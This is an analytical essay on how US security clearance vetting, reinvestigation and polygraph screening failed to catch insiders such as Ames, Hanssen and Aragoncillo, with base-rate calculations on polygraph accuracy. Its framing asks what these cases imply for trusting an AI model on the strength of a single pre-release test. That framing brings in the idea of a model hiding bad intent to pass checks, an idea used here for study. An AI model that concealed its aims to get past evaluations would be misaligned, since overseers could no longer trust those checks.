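# Cleared insiders who betrayed their agencies, what vetting missed, and what this implies for assessing AI models once

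## How security clearances work and how a check can fail

A security clearance is an official decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. The United States has three levels, based on the harm that disclosure would do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Information about intelligence sources and methods is usually also restricted as Sensitive Compartmented Information, which requires stricter vetting. About 4.2 million people held a clearance in October 2019, about 1.38 million of them at Top Secret, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023). To see a particular file, a clearance holder should also have a "need to know", meaning that the job requires it.

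Aldrich Ames, Robert Hanssen, Chelsea Manning, Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira all held Top Secret clearances when they disclosed secrets. Ames and Hanssen sold theirs to Moscow. Manning sent documents to the publisher WikiLeaks, Snowden gave them to journalists, and Teixeira posted them to a chat group on Discord. Many people regard Manning and Snowden as whistleblowers and dispute that they "betrayed" their agencies, but the question here is only what vetting found and missed.

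AI developers test a model before they release it, and much then depends on the result. How strongly do these five people's cases count against trusting an AI model on the basis of one such test?

In the table, a background investigation is the inquiry before someone receives a clearance, a periodic reinvestigation repeats that inquiry at fixed intervals, and a polygraph is what most people call a lie detector.

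| Person | Employer | Role | Years of disclosure | How discovered | Checks undergone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aldrich Ames | CIA | Operations officer working on the Soviet Union | 1985–1994 | A CIA and FBI search for a mole, in which his bank deposits stood out | Background investigation on entry; later reinvestigation; polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 |
| Robert Hanssen | FBI | Counterintelligence agent | 1979–2001, with breaks | A Russian source sold the FBI material from the KGB's file on him | Background investigation on entry; later reinvestigation; no polygraph |
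| Chelsea Manning | US Army | Intelligence analyst in Iraq | 2010 | An online confidant reported her to the authorities | Background investigation |
| Edward Snowden | Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor to the National Security Agency | Systems administrator, later analyst | 2013 | He named himself after the first newspaper articles | Background investigation and polygraph on joining the CIA, an earlier employer; reinvestigation in 2011 |
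| Jack Teixeira | Massachusetts Air National Guard | Computer network technician in an intelligence unit | 2022–2023 | The FBI traced the posts after the documents had spread online | Background investigation |

Routine vetting checks did not uncover any of the five insiders. Ames comes closest, since his money exposed him, but investigators looked closely at his accounts only after they had a list of people with access to the lost secrets. The table does not measure how well vetting works in general, because a table like this leaves out applicants whom an agency turned down and clearance holders whom a reinvestigation caught early.

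### From questionnaire to decision

People can apply for a security clearance only if a federal agency sponsors them for a job that needs one. They then fill in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), which covers homes, schools, jobs, relatives and associates, foreign contacts and travel, arrests, drug use, debts and some medical history. All the answers are self-reported. OPM, the federal personnel office, warns applicants that they can lose the job or the clearance, and be prosecuted, if they withhold or falsify information. A replacement form, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire, began a slow rollout in April 2026, and applicants fill that in themselves too.

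The investigation that follows sets those answers against other sources. For Top Secret the long-standing federal rule is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attachment B to Subpart B of Part 147*, which dates from 1998. (Ames and Hanssen joined their agencies long before that, under earlier arrangements, and newer standards are now coming in.) Under the rule investigators do the following:

- search federal agency files on the applicant and on any spouse or cohabitant;
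- verify every job of the past seven years, and interview supervisors or co-workers from each that lasted six months or more;
- confirm every home of the past three years through neighbours and records;
- interview any spouse whom the applicant divorced in the past ten years;
- run credit checks going back seven years and police checks going back ten;
- look up bankruptcies, divorces and other court actions;
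- speak to four references, of whom at least two must be "developed", which means that the investigator found them and the applicant did not put them forward.

Credit files, police records and court records exist regardless of what the applicant discloses, but checking them still depends slightly on the applicant's form. Police checks cover the places where the applicant has lived, worked or studied for six months or more, and the investigator learns of those places largely from the applicant. If the applicant omits an address, the investigator may not check with the police there, though the search of federal files may still reveal an arrest.

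Interviews with neighbours, colleagues and former spouses fall between self-report and records in how much they depend on the applicant. A former wife may well mention something her husband left off the form. But these witnesses can describe only what the applicant let them see, which is very little if he is a careful spy.

A trained interviewer also questions the applicant in person, and may do so again to clear up inconsistencies. The interview is still self-report, but it is better than the form because the interviewer can ask the applicant about the records.

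Some agencies add a polygraph, which records bodily reactions such as pulse, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Most do not, as Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the think tank RAND note in their guide for applicants, *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions* (2026). The polygraph's accuracy has long been disputed. Under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), an agency may not act against anyone solely on an examiner's technical reading. It also needs other significant information, and the obvious source is an admission during the test. To that extent, the polygraph is a way to press people to report more about themselves, and like other self-report, it can fail when they withhold the truth.

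Investigators collect all this material for an adjudicator, who makes the decision. The adjudicator is a federal employee, generally at the sponsoring agency, and applies the guidelines just named, which the Director of National Intelligence issues as Security Executive Agent. The thirteen guidelines cover subjects including allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, the handling of protected information and the use of computer systems. Each lists facts that raise concern and facts that lessen it.

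Adjudicators apply what the guidelines call the whole-person concept, weighing all reliable information about someone's life, favourable and unfavourable, past and present. In most cases, no single item decides the outcome. Adjudicators consider how serious and how recent the conduct was, how old the person was at the time, and whether it is likely to happen again. They can grant a clearance with a warning, or grant an exception where the agency can manage a specific risk. They must resolve any remaining doubt against the applicant.

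That last rule applies only once a doubt has arisen. Under the first guideline, the Security Executive Agent concedes that "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." A clearance therefore doesn't establish loyalty, because it records only that nobody found a bad enough sign. According to the guidelines, the whole process is also "predicated upon individuals providing relevant information" about themselves, which is why they treat a deliberate lie on the form as serious in its own right.

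The guideline on finances shows how much an explanation can matter. It lists "unexplained affluence", a standard of living out of line with known legal income, as a concern. A legal source for the money lessens that concern. Under the same list of mitigating facts, a person who disputes an overdue debt must supply documented proof, but the entry on affluence doesn't mention proof. A suspicious adjudicator can demand bank statements from an officer who claims a rich relative, but the guideline doesn't require it.

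The process is slow and, at this level, fairly expensive. In 2019, the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases took 172 days on average, according to the Congressional Research Service. By 2023, the standard price of the fuller type of investigation had reached $5,410, compared with $420 for the lighter type. Agencies may grant temporary access while an investigation is under way.

### After the clearance

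Agencies traditionally reinvestigated Top Secret holders within five years. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Attachment C to Subpart B of Part 147*, a reinvestigation involves a new SF-86, new credit and police checks, and interviews with the holder, two references and two neighbours. The agency may also ask the Treasury to search its databases of large cash transactions, foreign accounts and suspected money laundering. Of all the checks in the rule, this optional search seems the most likely to expose someone living on a foreign government's cash, which may never appear in a credit file.

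Most of these checks cover only the period since the previous investigation, so they tend not to find anything that an earlier investigation missed.

The government has now largely abandoned this cycle. At the end of June 2026 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon body that carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, ended periodic reinvestigations with a few exceptions, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). Continuous vetting, which combines automated record checks with follow-up of alerts, replaces them. Cleared staff at defence contractors must still report on themselves in a new questionnaire every five years, under DCSA's *Changes to the Five-Year Update Criteria* (2026).

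Between formal checks, clearance holders must report certain changes in their own lives. A briefing on the current rules, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, lists foreign travel, close foreign contacts, arrests, attempts by outsiders to obtain secrets, and, for Top Secret holders, foreign bank accounts, marriages, new cohabitants and "financial anomalies". An honest employee who reports a new foreign girlfriend or a gambling problem may get help before matters get worse. But the requirement is close to useless for catching spies, because it relies on them to report themselves.

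The same directive, in force since June 2017, requires clearance holders to report a colleague's unexplained affluence, heavy drinking, refusal to follow security rules or misuse of government computers. This channel is more promising because it draws on people who see the colleague every day and does not depend on that colleague's candour.

### Five ways a check can fail

Sometimes a check fails because nobody makes it. According to the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014), Congress's audit office, then the General Accounting Office, sampled 530 Defense Department investigations in 1999 and found that the vast majority fell short of federal standards. It also found 600,000 cases waiting for reinvestigation. An omitted check produces no adverse information, so it can pass for a clean result unless someone checks the file for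 gaps.

A second possibility is that someone makes the check and it turns up nothing. In the week of Ames's arrest, officials disclosed that he had passed CIA polygraphs in 1986 and 1991, while Moscow was allegedly paying him (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Spy Suspect Eluded CIA Safeguards*). Passing can be worse than not being checked, because it gives colleagues and security officers a reason to stop worrying. The spy may not need any skill to pass. A credit check is good at finding debts, but according to the government Ames paid cash for a half-million-dollar house, which would not show up as a debt.

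A check can also fail when it turns up something real and an official accepts an innocent explanation for it. When the CIA grew curious about how Ames could live so well on a government salary, he said that his wife's family had money, and apparently nobody tested the claim for some time. The lapse is understandable, because plenty of people do marry into money, and an official who regularly hears such explanations and finds that they are usually true will tend to stop testing them.

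In other cases, somebody notices a problem but the information never reaches the people who decide. After several espionage cases, co-workers said they had noticed unusual behaviour but had not known how or to whom to report it, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's briefing. Such failures are likely because the work is divided. Investigators gather information, adjudicators decide on the clearance, and supervisors watch the person at work, often in three different organisations, so a concern known to one may not be passed to the others.

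Finally, a sound judgment can become wrong later, because people's debts, marriages, grievances and politics change while the clearance stays in force. Agencies must also generally accept one another's clearances, so a decision made for one job can be used for another. Aaron Alexis, who shot twelve people dead at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, got in with credentials from his job as a subcontractor's technician. The House Oversight Committee Democratic staff found that he had qualified for that job through a Secret clearance from his time in the Navy Reserve. Whether or not the Navy was right to grant that clearance in 2008, the decision was five years old by then and was being used for a different job.

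One case can involve several of these failures, and they do not all have the same remedy. Checking more often helps when a judgment is out of date, but it helps much less when the check cannot detect what it is meant to detect. Ames, for example, passed a polygraph and then passed another five years later.

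## Robert Hanssen: checks the FBI did not make, 1979 to 2001

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow over much of the same period as Aldrich Ames, never took a polygraph in his 25-year career. Ames passed two while he was spying. The main public account of Hanssen's case is *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. Investigators interviewed more than 200 people for it and questioned Hanssen at length.

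Hanssen had qualified as an accountant and served in the Chicago police before he joined the FBI in January 1976. The background investigation found no sign that he might spy. He had serious insecurities and a fascination with espionage dating from his youth, but neither emerged when he applied, and the usual record checks and interviews probably would not have found them.

In November 1979, eight months after he moved to a counterintelligence squad in New York, Hanssen delivered a package to an officer of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He took at least $21,000 from the GRU before he stopped in the spring of 1981. In October 1985 he volunteered to the KGB, and for six years he sold it the names of American sources, plans for nuclear war and details of current spy investigations. He stopped in December 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart, and started again in 1999.

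*A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by a commission led by the former FBI and CIA director William Webster, reports that Hanssen gave Moscow about 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks, for which he received some $600,000 in cash and diamonds. At least three of the people he named to Moscow lost their lives.

### Security based on trust

Before Hanssen's arrest, the FBI did not require its serving staff to take polygraphs. Other intelligence agencies used regular polygraphs, financial disclosure and reviews of computer use. The Inspector General said the FBI "trusted that its employees would remain loyal throughout their careers".

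After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in the FBI's National Security Division asked for random polygraphs. The Bureau's most senior officials refused, largely because they feared the test would mark innocent employees as liars. That fear was reasonable, given how disputed the polygraph's accuracy is.

The best argument for giving Hanssen a polygraph is that it might have deterred him. He told his debriefers that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. It is less clear that the test would have caught him. The Inspector General wrote of what would have happened "when he failed", as if failure were certain, but Ames had passed twice.

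That claim is convenient for a convicted spy, and his behaviour in July 1993 doesn't fit it well. He approached a GRU officer in the garage of the officer's apartment building, introduced himself as an FBI agent who had worked for the KGB, and tried to hand over a package. The officer refused it, and the Russians protested to the US government. The FBI opened an investigation, which Hanssen followed on the Bureau's computers, but it never identified him.

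### The reinvestigation of 1996

The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen only once, in 1996, twenty years after it hired him. If it had reinvestigated him every five years, it would have done so in 1981, 1986 and 1991, and he was spying for at least part of each of those years. In 1996 he was not spying and had taken no money from Moscow for more than four years.

The people who reinvestigated Hanssen did not have his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They spoke mainly to references he had supplied and did not interview him. They had to collect information but did not have to analyse it or recommend anything. Even this limited inquiry raised concerns about his finances and his contacts with a Russian defector, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007), but nobody pursued them.

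The missing files may have mattered less than they seem to. Hanssen had broken security rules for years, but his superiors had recorded none of it in his security file, so an investigator would have learned little from it. His personnel file presumably showed the letter of censure and five-day suspension he received after a physical altercation with a female colleague, which reflected badly on him but did not point to espionage.

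Credit reports would probably have shown debt, if anything. Hanssen's spending regularly exceeded his salary, and in the mid-1990s his mother gave him more than $94,000. His bank records were much more revealing, because in the late 1980s he had deposited large amounts of KGB cash in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters.

The FBI never asked Hanssen for a detailed financial disclosure form, where he would have had to list that account or lie about it. Fox News' *U.S. Security Study* reported that a presidential order required such disclosures from agents who handled the most closely guarded secrets, and that the Bureau had not complied. Hanssen told the Webster commission that only a complete examination of his finances and bank deposits could have exposed him.

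Hanssen's spending left other evidence. In August 1991 he bought a Mercedes for Priscilla Galey, a stripper with whom he had a relationship, and registered it in her name at his home address. According to Time, anyone who looked would have found this in a widely available commercial database of vehicle registrations.

The FBI would have had to check a disclosure form against bank records, because employees fill in the form themselves. Hanssen had stories ready about family wealth and successful investments, much as Ames had one about his wife's relatives.

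### What family and colleagues noticed

Hanssen did not look like a spy to the people around him. He had six children, went to mass every day and was firmly anti-Communist. He did not gamble, had no problem with drink or drugs, and did not spend conspicuously. People did notice some unexplained money at home and a long habit of mishandling secrets at work. The table draws on the Inspector General's two reviews and the Webster commission.

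| Date | What happened | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 1981 | His wife, Bonnie, came upon him reading a message from the GRU | His wife, and soon a priest and a lawyer | None of them told the FBI; by Hanssen's account, the priest suggested that he give the money to charity |
| About 1987 | He disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector whom he was debriefing | Colleagues and a supervisor | Colleagues tried informally to restrict what he saw; nobody documented the breach or took formal action |
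| August 1990 | His wife found $5,000 in cash in his dresser drawer | Hanssen's brother-in-law, Mark Wauck, himself an FBI agent | Wauck told a supervisor in Chicago, who dismissed the matter |
| 1992 | He broke into the computers of colleagues and superiors | FBI managers, because he told them | They accepted that he was demonstrating a security flaw |
| 1992–1994 | He told British intelligence about a sensitive FBI investigation, against a management decision | FBI managers | The breach hurt his prospects of promotion, but nobody put it in his security file |
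| 1995–2000 | Technicians found a password-breaking program on his FBI computer at the State Department | The technicians and the FBI's security programmes manager | The manager took no action after Hanssen said he had needed it to connect a colour printer |
| 1997 | Earl Pitts, an FBI agent convicted of spying, told debriefers that Hanssen had hacked into an FBI computer | The debriefers | The FBI did not follow this up, because it already knew of the intrusion |
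| 1995–2001 | He searched the FBI's case system for his own name and address | Nobody | The FBI reviewed the system's logs only when someone had made an allegation |

Wauck's report was probably the FBI's best chance to catch Hanssen. It came in the middle of his most active period, when an examination of his bank accounts would have shown repeated cash deposits he could not explain. Wauck and the supervisor later remembered their conversation very differently, but the Inspector General believed Wauck had said enough to warrant some follow-up. The supervisor did not act on the report, partly because no rule required him to pass it on. The FBI also had no office that collected such reports.

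In 1992 Hanssen, nervous about his computer break-in, covered himself by reporting it as a favour to the Bureau's computer security. His managers believed him, and five years later the Bureau ignored Pitts because it already knew about the break-in. According to CBS News' *To Catch A Spy*, Pitts told his debriefers that they might want to look at Hanssen, which would be a more direct warning than the Webster commission's account suggests.

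The FBI did not need to think Hanssen was a spy to restrict his access. The Inspector General concluded that his breaches showed he was unfit to handle sensitive information, whether or not they pointed to espionage. David Szady, who ran the FBI's hunt for the mole, defended the Bureau to CBS News by asking whether you would have a spy if all you knew was that a man had hacked into a computer or paid $75,000 for a home improvement. You probably would not, and most people who did either would be innocent of espionage.

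Hanssen searched the FBI's case system for his own name, his address and the places where he left packages for the Russians, to see whether the FBI was watching. The searches for his own name are the hardest to explain away. The system could log these searches, and Justice Department regulations required the audit function, but the FBI rarely used it. A routine review of the logs would not have required Hanssen to be honest or a colleague to report him.

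### The hunt for a mole and the wrong man

In 1985 and 1986 the FBI and CIA lost nearly every important source they had working against the Soviet Union. An FBI task force reported in September 1987 that it had found no evidence of a Soviet spy in the Bureau. The task force had tried to identify which employees knew about the two most valuable sources, but it could not because the FBI had controlled its documents so badly. It did not investigate any of these employees. A second study, in November 1988, reviewed more than 50 compromised operations and suggested that a spy in the CIA was the more likely explanation.

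In March 1993 a joint team listed 40 CIA employees who had had access to the lost operations. It made no comparable list of FBI employees. The team's main success was identifying Ames, but his arrest did not account for all the losses, and the FBI began looking for a second spy, again in the CIA.

The FBI suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA counterintelligence officer. Kelley had worked out a method Moscow used to communicate secretly with its agents, which led to Felix Bloch, an American diplomat suspected of spying (*Veteran counterspy Brian Kelley dies*, Bangor Daily News, 2011). Someone warned the Russians, and the case against Bloch collapsed. Kelley said that only about seven people at the CIA had known of the case, and that investigators had ruled out all of them except him. But people at the FBI also knew, including Hanssen, who had told the KGB.

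The Inspector General, who does not name Kelley, thought the initial choice of suspect was understandable given the information available. What followed is much harder to defend. The FBI gave Kelley a polygraph on a pretext, and he passed. According to his lawyer, John Moustakas, the investigators took this as a sign that he was a spy skilled enough to beat the test. They then sent an agent posing as a Russian to his door to offer him a passport and an escape. Kelley reported the visit to the FBI the next morning, and according to Moustakas, the team decided that he had seen through the trick.

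Moustakas was not neutral, but the Inspector General also found that the squad had lost "a measure of objectivity", partly because its members believed an objective, scientific process had produced their suspect. They found a map of a local park in Kelley's house and thought the marks on it showed where he exchanged documents with the Russians, but it was his jogging map. Hanssen lived even closer to the park than Kelley did.

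In February 1999 Thomas Kimmel, a senior FBI agent, argued that the Bureau should examine its own staff. The Russians had shown surprisingly little interest in what Pitts could offer, so he thought they might have a better source inside the Bureau. Kimmel says he was told that the FBI was 99.9 percent sure it had no spy. Szady rejects the charge that the Bureau was unwilling to investigate itself, and says the leads kept pointing back to the CIA. But according to the Inspector General, the FBI had information suggesting that the mole might be one of its own, yet never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any FBI employee.

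Kelley learned he was a suspect in August 1999, when investigators confronted him at CIA headquarters. The CIA suspended him with pay, for about a year and a half according to CBS News and for 21 months according to The Week's *Brian Kelley, 1943–2011*. Investigators told his sisters, friends and colleagues that he was a Russian agent, and took his daughter, who also worked for the CIA, into an interview room to tell her the same. About a third of the roughly 25 investigators believed he was telling the truth. The FBI still sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that presented him as a spy and left out several senior managers' doubts.

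In the spring of 1999, Hanssen found documents about the ongoing hunt in the case system, where employees had uploaded them by mistake, and within a day he had the CIA suspect's name. He said he wanted to warn the KGB to "save" the man. He was also badly in debt by then, and he went back to selling secrets.

The FBI eventually let people in Moscow know that it would pay well for evidence against Kelley, and it bought a Russian intelligence file with a tape of the spy talking to his handler. Pete Earley, an author who knew Kelley, puts the price at $7 million. The voice on the tape was not Kelley's. Some of the team suggested that Kelley had used an intermediary, until someone from the FBI recognised the speaker as Hanssen.

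In January 2001 the Bureau offered Hanssen a senior post to bring him back to headquarters, where it could watch him. On February 18, two months before he was due to retire, agents arrested him after he left a package for the Russians. Kelley returned to the CIA and retired in 2007.

### How much was his own skill?

The Inspector General concluded that Hanssen was no "master spy" and had lasted so long because of deep faults in the FBI's security and counterintelligence work. He communicated with the KGB through an FBI telephone line and answering machine, suggested that the KGB recruit his best friend, and set up an FBI camera at a site where he exchanged packages with the GRU. Ordinary controls would have given the FBI several chances to notice him.

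Hanssen did keep his name from the Russians, which was an excellent precaution. The Inspector General's 2007 review calls recruiting sources inside hostile intelligence services the most valuable tool for finding moles. Such a source could not easily name a man the KGB knew only as "Ramon Garcia", which may be why the FBI needed a recording of his voice. He also stopped spying at a good time, in December 1991, when the FBI and CIA were starting a new mole hunt and he knew about it.

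Hanssen was also lucky. Ames had given the KGB the names of the FBI's two best Soviet sources in June 1985, four months before Hanssen did, so their loss had another explanation.

Missing checks don't fully explain why spies went undetected either, because the CIA used polygraphs and Ames still spied for nine years. The Inspector General's case is strongest on the computer searches and bank deposits, which left records that Hanssen would have struggled to explain, and weaker on the polygraph, which he might have passed.

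### The reforms and Leandro Aragoncillo

After the arrest, the FBI introduced many of the checks it had lacked. In April 2002 it added a polygraph to the five-year reinvestigation of staff in its counterintelligence, counterterrorism and security divisions, and in August 2003 it began random tests. By September 2005 the polygraph programme applied to all employees. The number of people subject to it rose from 550 in 2001 to 18,384 in 2005, according to the Inspector General's 2007 review. But the FBI gave only 4,721 of these tests in fiscal years 2002 to 2005, so most of those people could not yet have taken one.

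The FBI began financial disclosure in 2003 with its most senior executives. By 2006 about 10,000 employees had to file, and the FBI hoped to reach all 19,000 with access to Sensitive Compartmented Information by 2008. Software did the first analysis of their filings, to flag unexplained wealth and heavy debt.

The 2007 review followed up the 21 recommendations the Inspector General had made four years earlier and found significant progress on most of them. The FBI had set up a unit to look for spies in its own ranks, but for several years it also gave the unit other work, and it had only recently agreed to stop. It still had no fully working central store for adverse information about employees. It had abandoned the planned replacement for its case system in January 2005, and it had only one instructor to train people on the old one. The security officers who interviewed employees for reinvestigations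 received only the questionnaire the employee had filled in, much as in 1996.

By then a real case had also tested the reforms. Leandro Aragoncillo, a former Marine, worked in the Vice President's office from 1999 to 2002 and passed classified information from there to Philippine politicians and officials. In 2003 he applied to become an FBI analyst. His credit report showed heavy debt and a large recent payment to a creditor, but the FBI recorded that the report "disclosed no pertinent information". In April 2004 a polygraph examiner asked him whether he had ever given classified information to an unauthorised person. He said no, and the test showed no sign of deception.

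The FBI gave him a Top Secret clearance but noted that he could not have access to Sensitive Compartmented Information, because two of his siblings were not US citizens. That August he stated on a form that he had no such relatives. A week later the FBI approved the access, although its own file contradicted his statement.

Aragoncillo began misusing the case system in September 2004. On November 5 a colleague saw on his screen the results of a search for "Philippines" and "corruption", which had nothing to do with his work. She reported it to the security officer the same day and told him that people had become more careful since Hanssen. The officer doubted there was a problem, since Aragoncillo's screen faced the room and Aragoncillo had worked at the White House. The officer walked through the office a couple of times and saw nothing unusual. He did not ask anyone to check the computer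 logs.

In March 2005 immigration officials called the FBI to ask why Aragoncillo was involving himself in the case of a former Philippine police official they had arrested. The security officer took part in the call but did not connect it with the November report until June. Headquarters treated the matter as possible misconduct and did not order an audit.

When someone finally ran an audit in July, it showed that Aragoncillo had been searching for his own name, as Hanssen had. A wider audit found that he had downloaded or printed 106 documents unrelated to his job. The FBI opened an espionage investigation within days and arrested him in September. He was later sentenced to ten years in prison.

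The polygraph, the review of his finances and the check on his relatives all failed in this case. Colleagues did better than in Hanssen's time, noticing something wrong and reporting it promptly. The log audit also worked well once somebody used it, but that was eight months after the report, because the officer who received the report did not think it serious enough to check. After the review, John Miller, an FBI assistant director, said that the Bureau fully intended to carry out the remaining measures but gave no date, according to Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest*.

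### Polygraph results that nobody resolves

Regular polygraphs also produced a steady supply of results that the FBI had to follow up. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Response to Unresolved Results* (2018) examined the files of 78 employees and 12 applicants from fiscal years 2014 to 2016. In each case, the test had raised a discrepancy or security concern that needed further work.

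For the 53 employees whose cases the reviewers could time, the FBI took an average of 357 days from starting an investigation to deciding on the clearance. The slowest investigation alone lasted 940 days. Employees generally kept their access in the meantime. Some who could not pass several polygraphs kept it for long periods without the risk assessments that FBI policy required. Investigators did not always use all the information the Bureau held or report misconduct that came to light.

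An unresolved result is not evidence that someone is a spy, and the public summary of the review identifies no spies among the 78. Inquiries are long partly because it takes time to treat employees fairly when a test may be wrong, and an agency may not act on an examiner's technical reading alone. But if the employee is a spy, he may keep his access for another year after the test raises a concern.

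The FBI was stricter with the 12 applicants and, as its policy required, offered none of them a job while the results were unresolved. The FBI loses little by turning away an applicant, but if it suspends a long-serving employee, it loses his work and may damage an innocent person's career, as the CIA did with Kelley.

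## How well polygraphs and warning signs identify spies

When an FBI employee's polygraph raises a concern that nobody can resolve, the chance that the employee is a spy depends partly on the test's accuracy and even more on how rare spies are. The same is true of debt, heavy drinking, grievances and the other conduct that agencies treat as warning signs, although their accuracy is much harder to estimate.

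### What the examiner measures

A polygraph records blood pressure, pulse, breathing and sweating. A polygraph examiner interviewed for NPR's *The FBI and other agencies are using polygraphs to find leakers* (2025) described three stages of a test. The examiner first gathers information from the subject and may share the questions in advance. He then asks about a dozen questions while the polygraph is recording. Afterwards the subject can discuss some of the results, and a worried person may admit something while explaining himself.

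Fear, anger and embarrassment can produce the same reactions as lying, so examiners compare a person's reactions to different kinds of questions. In the most common format, the comparison question test, relevant questions directly concern the matter under investigation. Comparison questions concern something else, and the examiner words them so that everyone will lie in reply or at least feel unsure. A liar should react more strongly to the relevant questions and an innocent person to the comparison questions, according to *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021). But an innocent person who dreads a false accusation may also react strongly to the relevant questions, because he could lose his job over them.

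A polygraph works best when the examiner can ask about a known event. The main scientific review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), gives the example "Did you take the file home yesterday?" The person being tested knows what a truthful answer would be. In screening, the examiner has no known event to ask about and has to ask whether the person has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person. An officer who once complained to his wife about an operation may not know whether the truthful answer is yes.

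General questions like this also resemble comparison questions, which probably weakens the contrast between the two. The National Research Council found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers. Screening applicants is even harder because the examiner must predict future conduct from past conduct of a different kind. For example, the examiner may have to judge whether someone who lies about old drug use is more likely to spy.

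### The evidence on accuracy

The National Research Council based its estimates on 57 studies. Fifty were laboratory studies, which covered 3,099 examinations. Researchers in these studies typically had some volunteers commit a mock crime and lie about it. The volunteers were mostly students, military trainees and other people who were easy to recruit. The other seven studies used 582 examinations from real criminal cases.

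The review measured accuracy with an index that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. If an examiner tests one liar and one truthful person, the index is the chance that the liar gets the more suspicious score. It is not the percentage of correct results, which also depends on where the examiner sets the passing score and what share of subjects are lying.

The median accuracy score for polygraphs was 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies. These scores are respectable, but results varied widely between studies. In studies where examiners wrongly failed about 10% of truthful people, they caught between 43% and 100% of the liars.

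The National Research Council thought even these medians were probably too high. Laboratory volunteers have little to lose, and researchers test them under controlled conditions soon after the mock crime. Field studies need an independent way to establish who was lying, and they often rely on confessions. But an examiner who thinks a suspect is lying will press him to confess, and is less likely to press a suspect who has passed. A guilty person who beats the test may therefore never confess, and his case may never enter the study, which could in principle make a poor test look very accurate.

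There was much less evidence on screening itself. None of the 57 studies examined real screening, though four simulated it by asking general questions after a staged incident. One of these, a Defense Department study of its own Test for Espionage and Sabotage, reported an accuracy of 0.90. But an examiner who wrongly judged a truthful person deceptive could look for an innocent explanation and have that person removed from the data, while nobody looked for reasons to remove the liars whom examiners had caught.

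The only study of real screening covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, and it fell below the review's minimum standard of quality. The tests' accuracy was 0.81, but the examiners asked about matters such as bankruptcy and marijuana, which have little to do with espionage.

In several of the screening studies, examiners could often tell that someone was lying but could not reliably tell which question he was lying about. A spy might therefore fail the test, face follow-up questions on the wrong subject, admit to something minor and satisfy the examiner.

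The National Research Council concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents detect lies "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" when the subjects have not been trained to beat them. It judged that polygraph screening is almost certainly less accurate. It also worried about countermeasures, because people can deliberately alter every reaction that the polygraph records. Some countermeasures apparently work in the laboratory. The public research did not establish whether they would fool an examiner trained to spot them, but foreign intelligence services have strong reason to find out.

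### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

To show what these figures mean for an agency, the National Research Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy of 0.90, higher than it thought polygraphs could achieve. The agency can choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a failure. The table gives the council's expected results for two such thresholds, and the last two rows are calculated from those results.

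| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Share of failures who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Spies among those who pass | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 |

The share of failures who are spies follows from three numbers. Sensitivity is the share of spies who fail the test, the false-positive rate is the share of loyal employees who fail it, and the base rate is the share of all employees who are spies. The formula is:

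$$\text{share of failures who are spies} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

At the first threshold the sensitivity is 0.8, the false-positive rate is about 0.16 (1,598 out of 9,990) and the base rate is 0.001:

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.001}{0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.16 \times 0.999} = \frac{0.0008}{0.1606} \approx 0.005$$

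About one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. At the second threshold, the sensitivity falls to 0.2 and the false-positive rate to 0.0039:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.001}{0.2 \times 0.001 + 0.0039 \times 0.999} = \frac{0.0002}{0.0041} \approx 0.049$$

A failure now means more, but eight of the ten spies have passed.

The share of people failing the test who are guilty depends mostly on the base rate. If police gave the same test to 10,000 suspects, half of them guilty, 83% of those who failed would be guilty at the first threshold and 98% at the second. So a detective who trusts the polygraph and a scientist who thinks it useless for screening can both be right.

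A leak inquiry falls in between. In August 2026, investigators tested roughly 50 people on the Pentagon's Joint Staff over leaks to the press, according to Hindustan Times' *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*. If one of the 50 was a leaker and the test was as accurate as in the table's first column, about eight innocent people would fail, and the leaker would have an 80% chance of failing too. Those results might help narrow a search, but they would be a very poor basis for dismissing anyone.

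Agencies would struggle to use the first threshold. The FBI took almost a year on average to settle the unresolved cases described earlier, and an agency that tested 10,000 people this way would have 1,606 such cases. According to the National Research Council, the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved cases, and some of the officers were in effect suspended for years. Doctors can use an imperfect screening test when they have a more accurate test for the people it flags, but the polygraph has no such follow-up test. Bank records and computer logs could perhaps serve that purpose for some spies, but an agency can check those without giving anyone a polygraph first.

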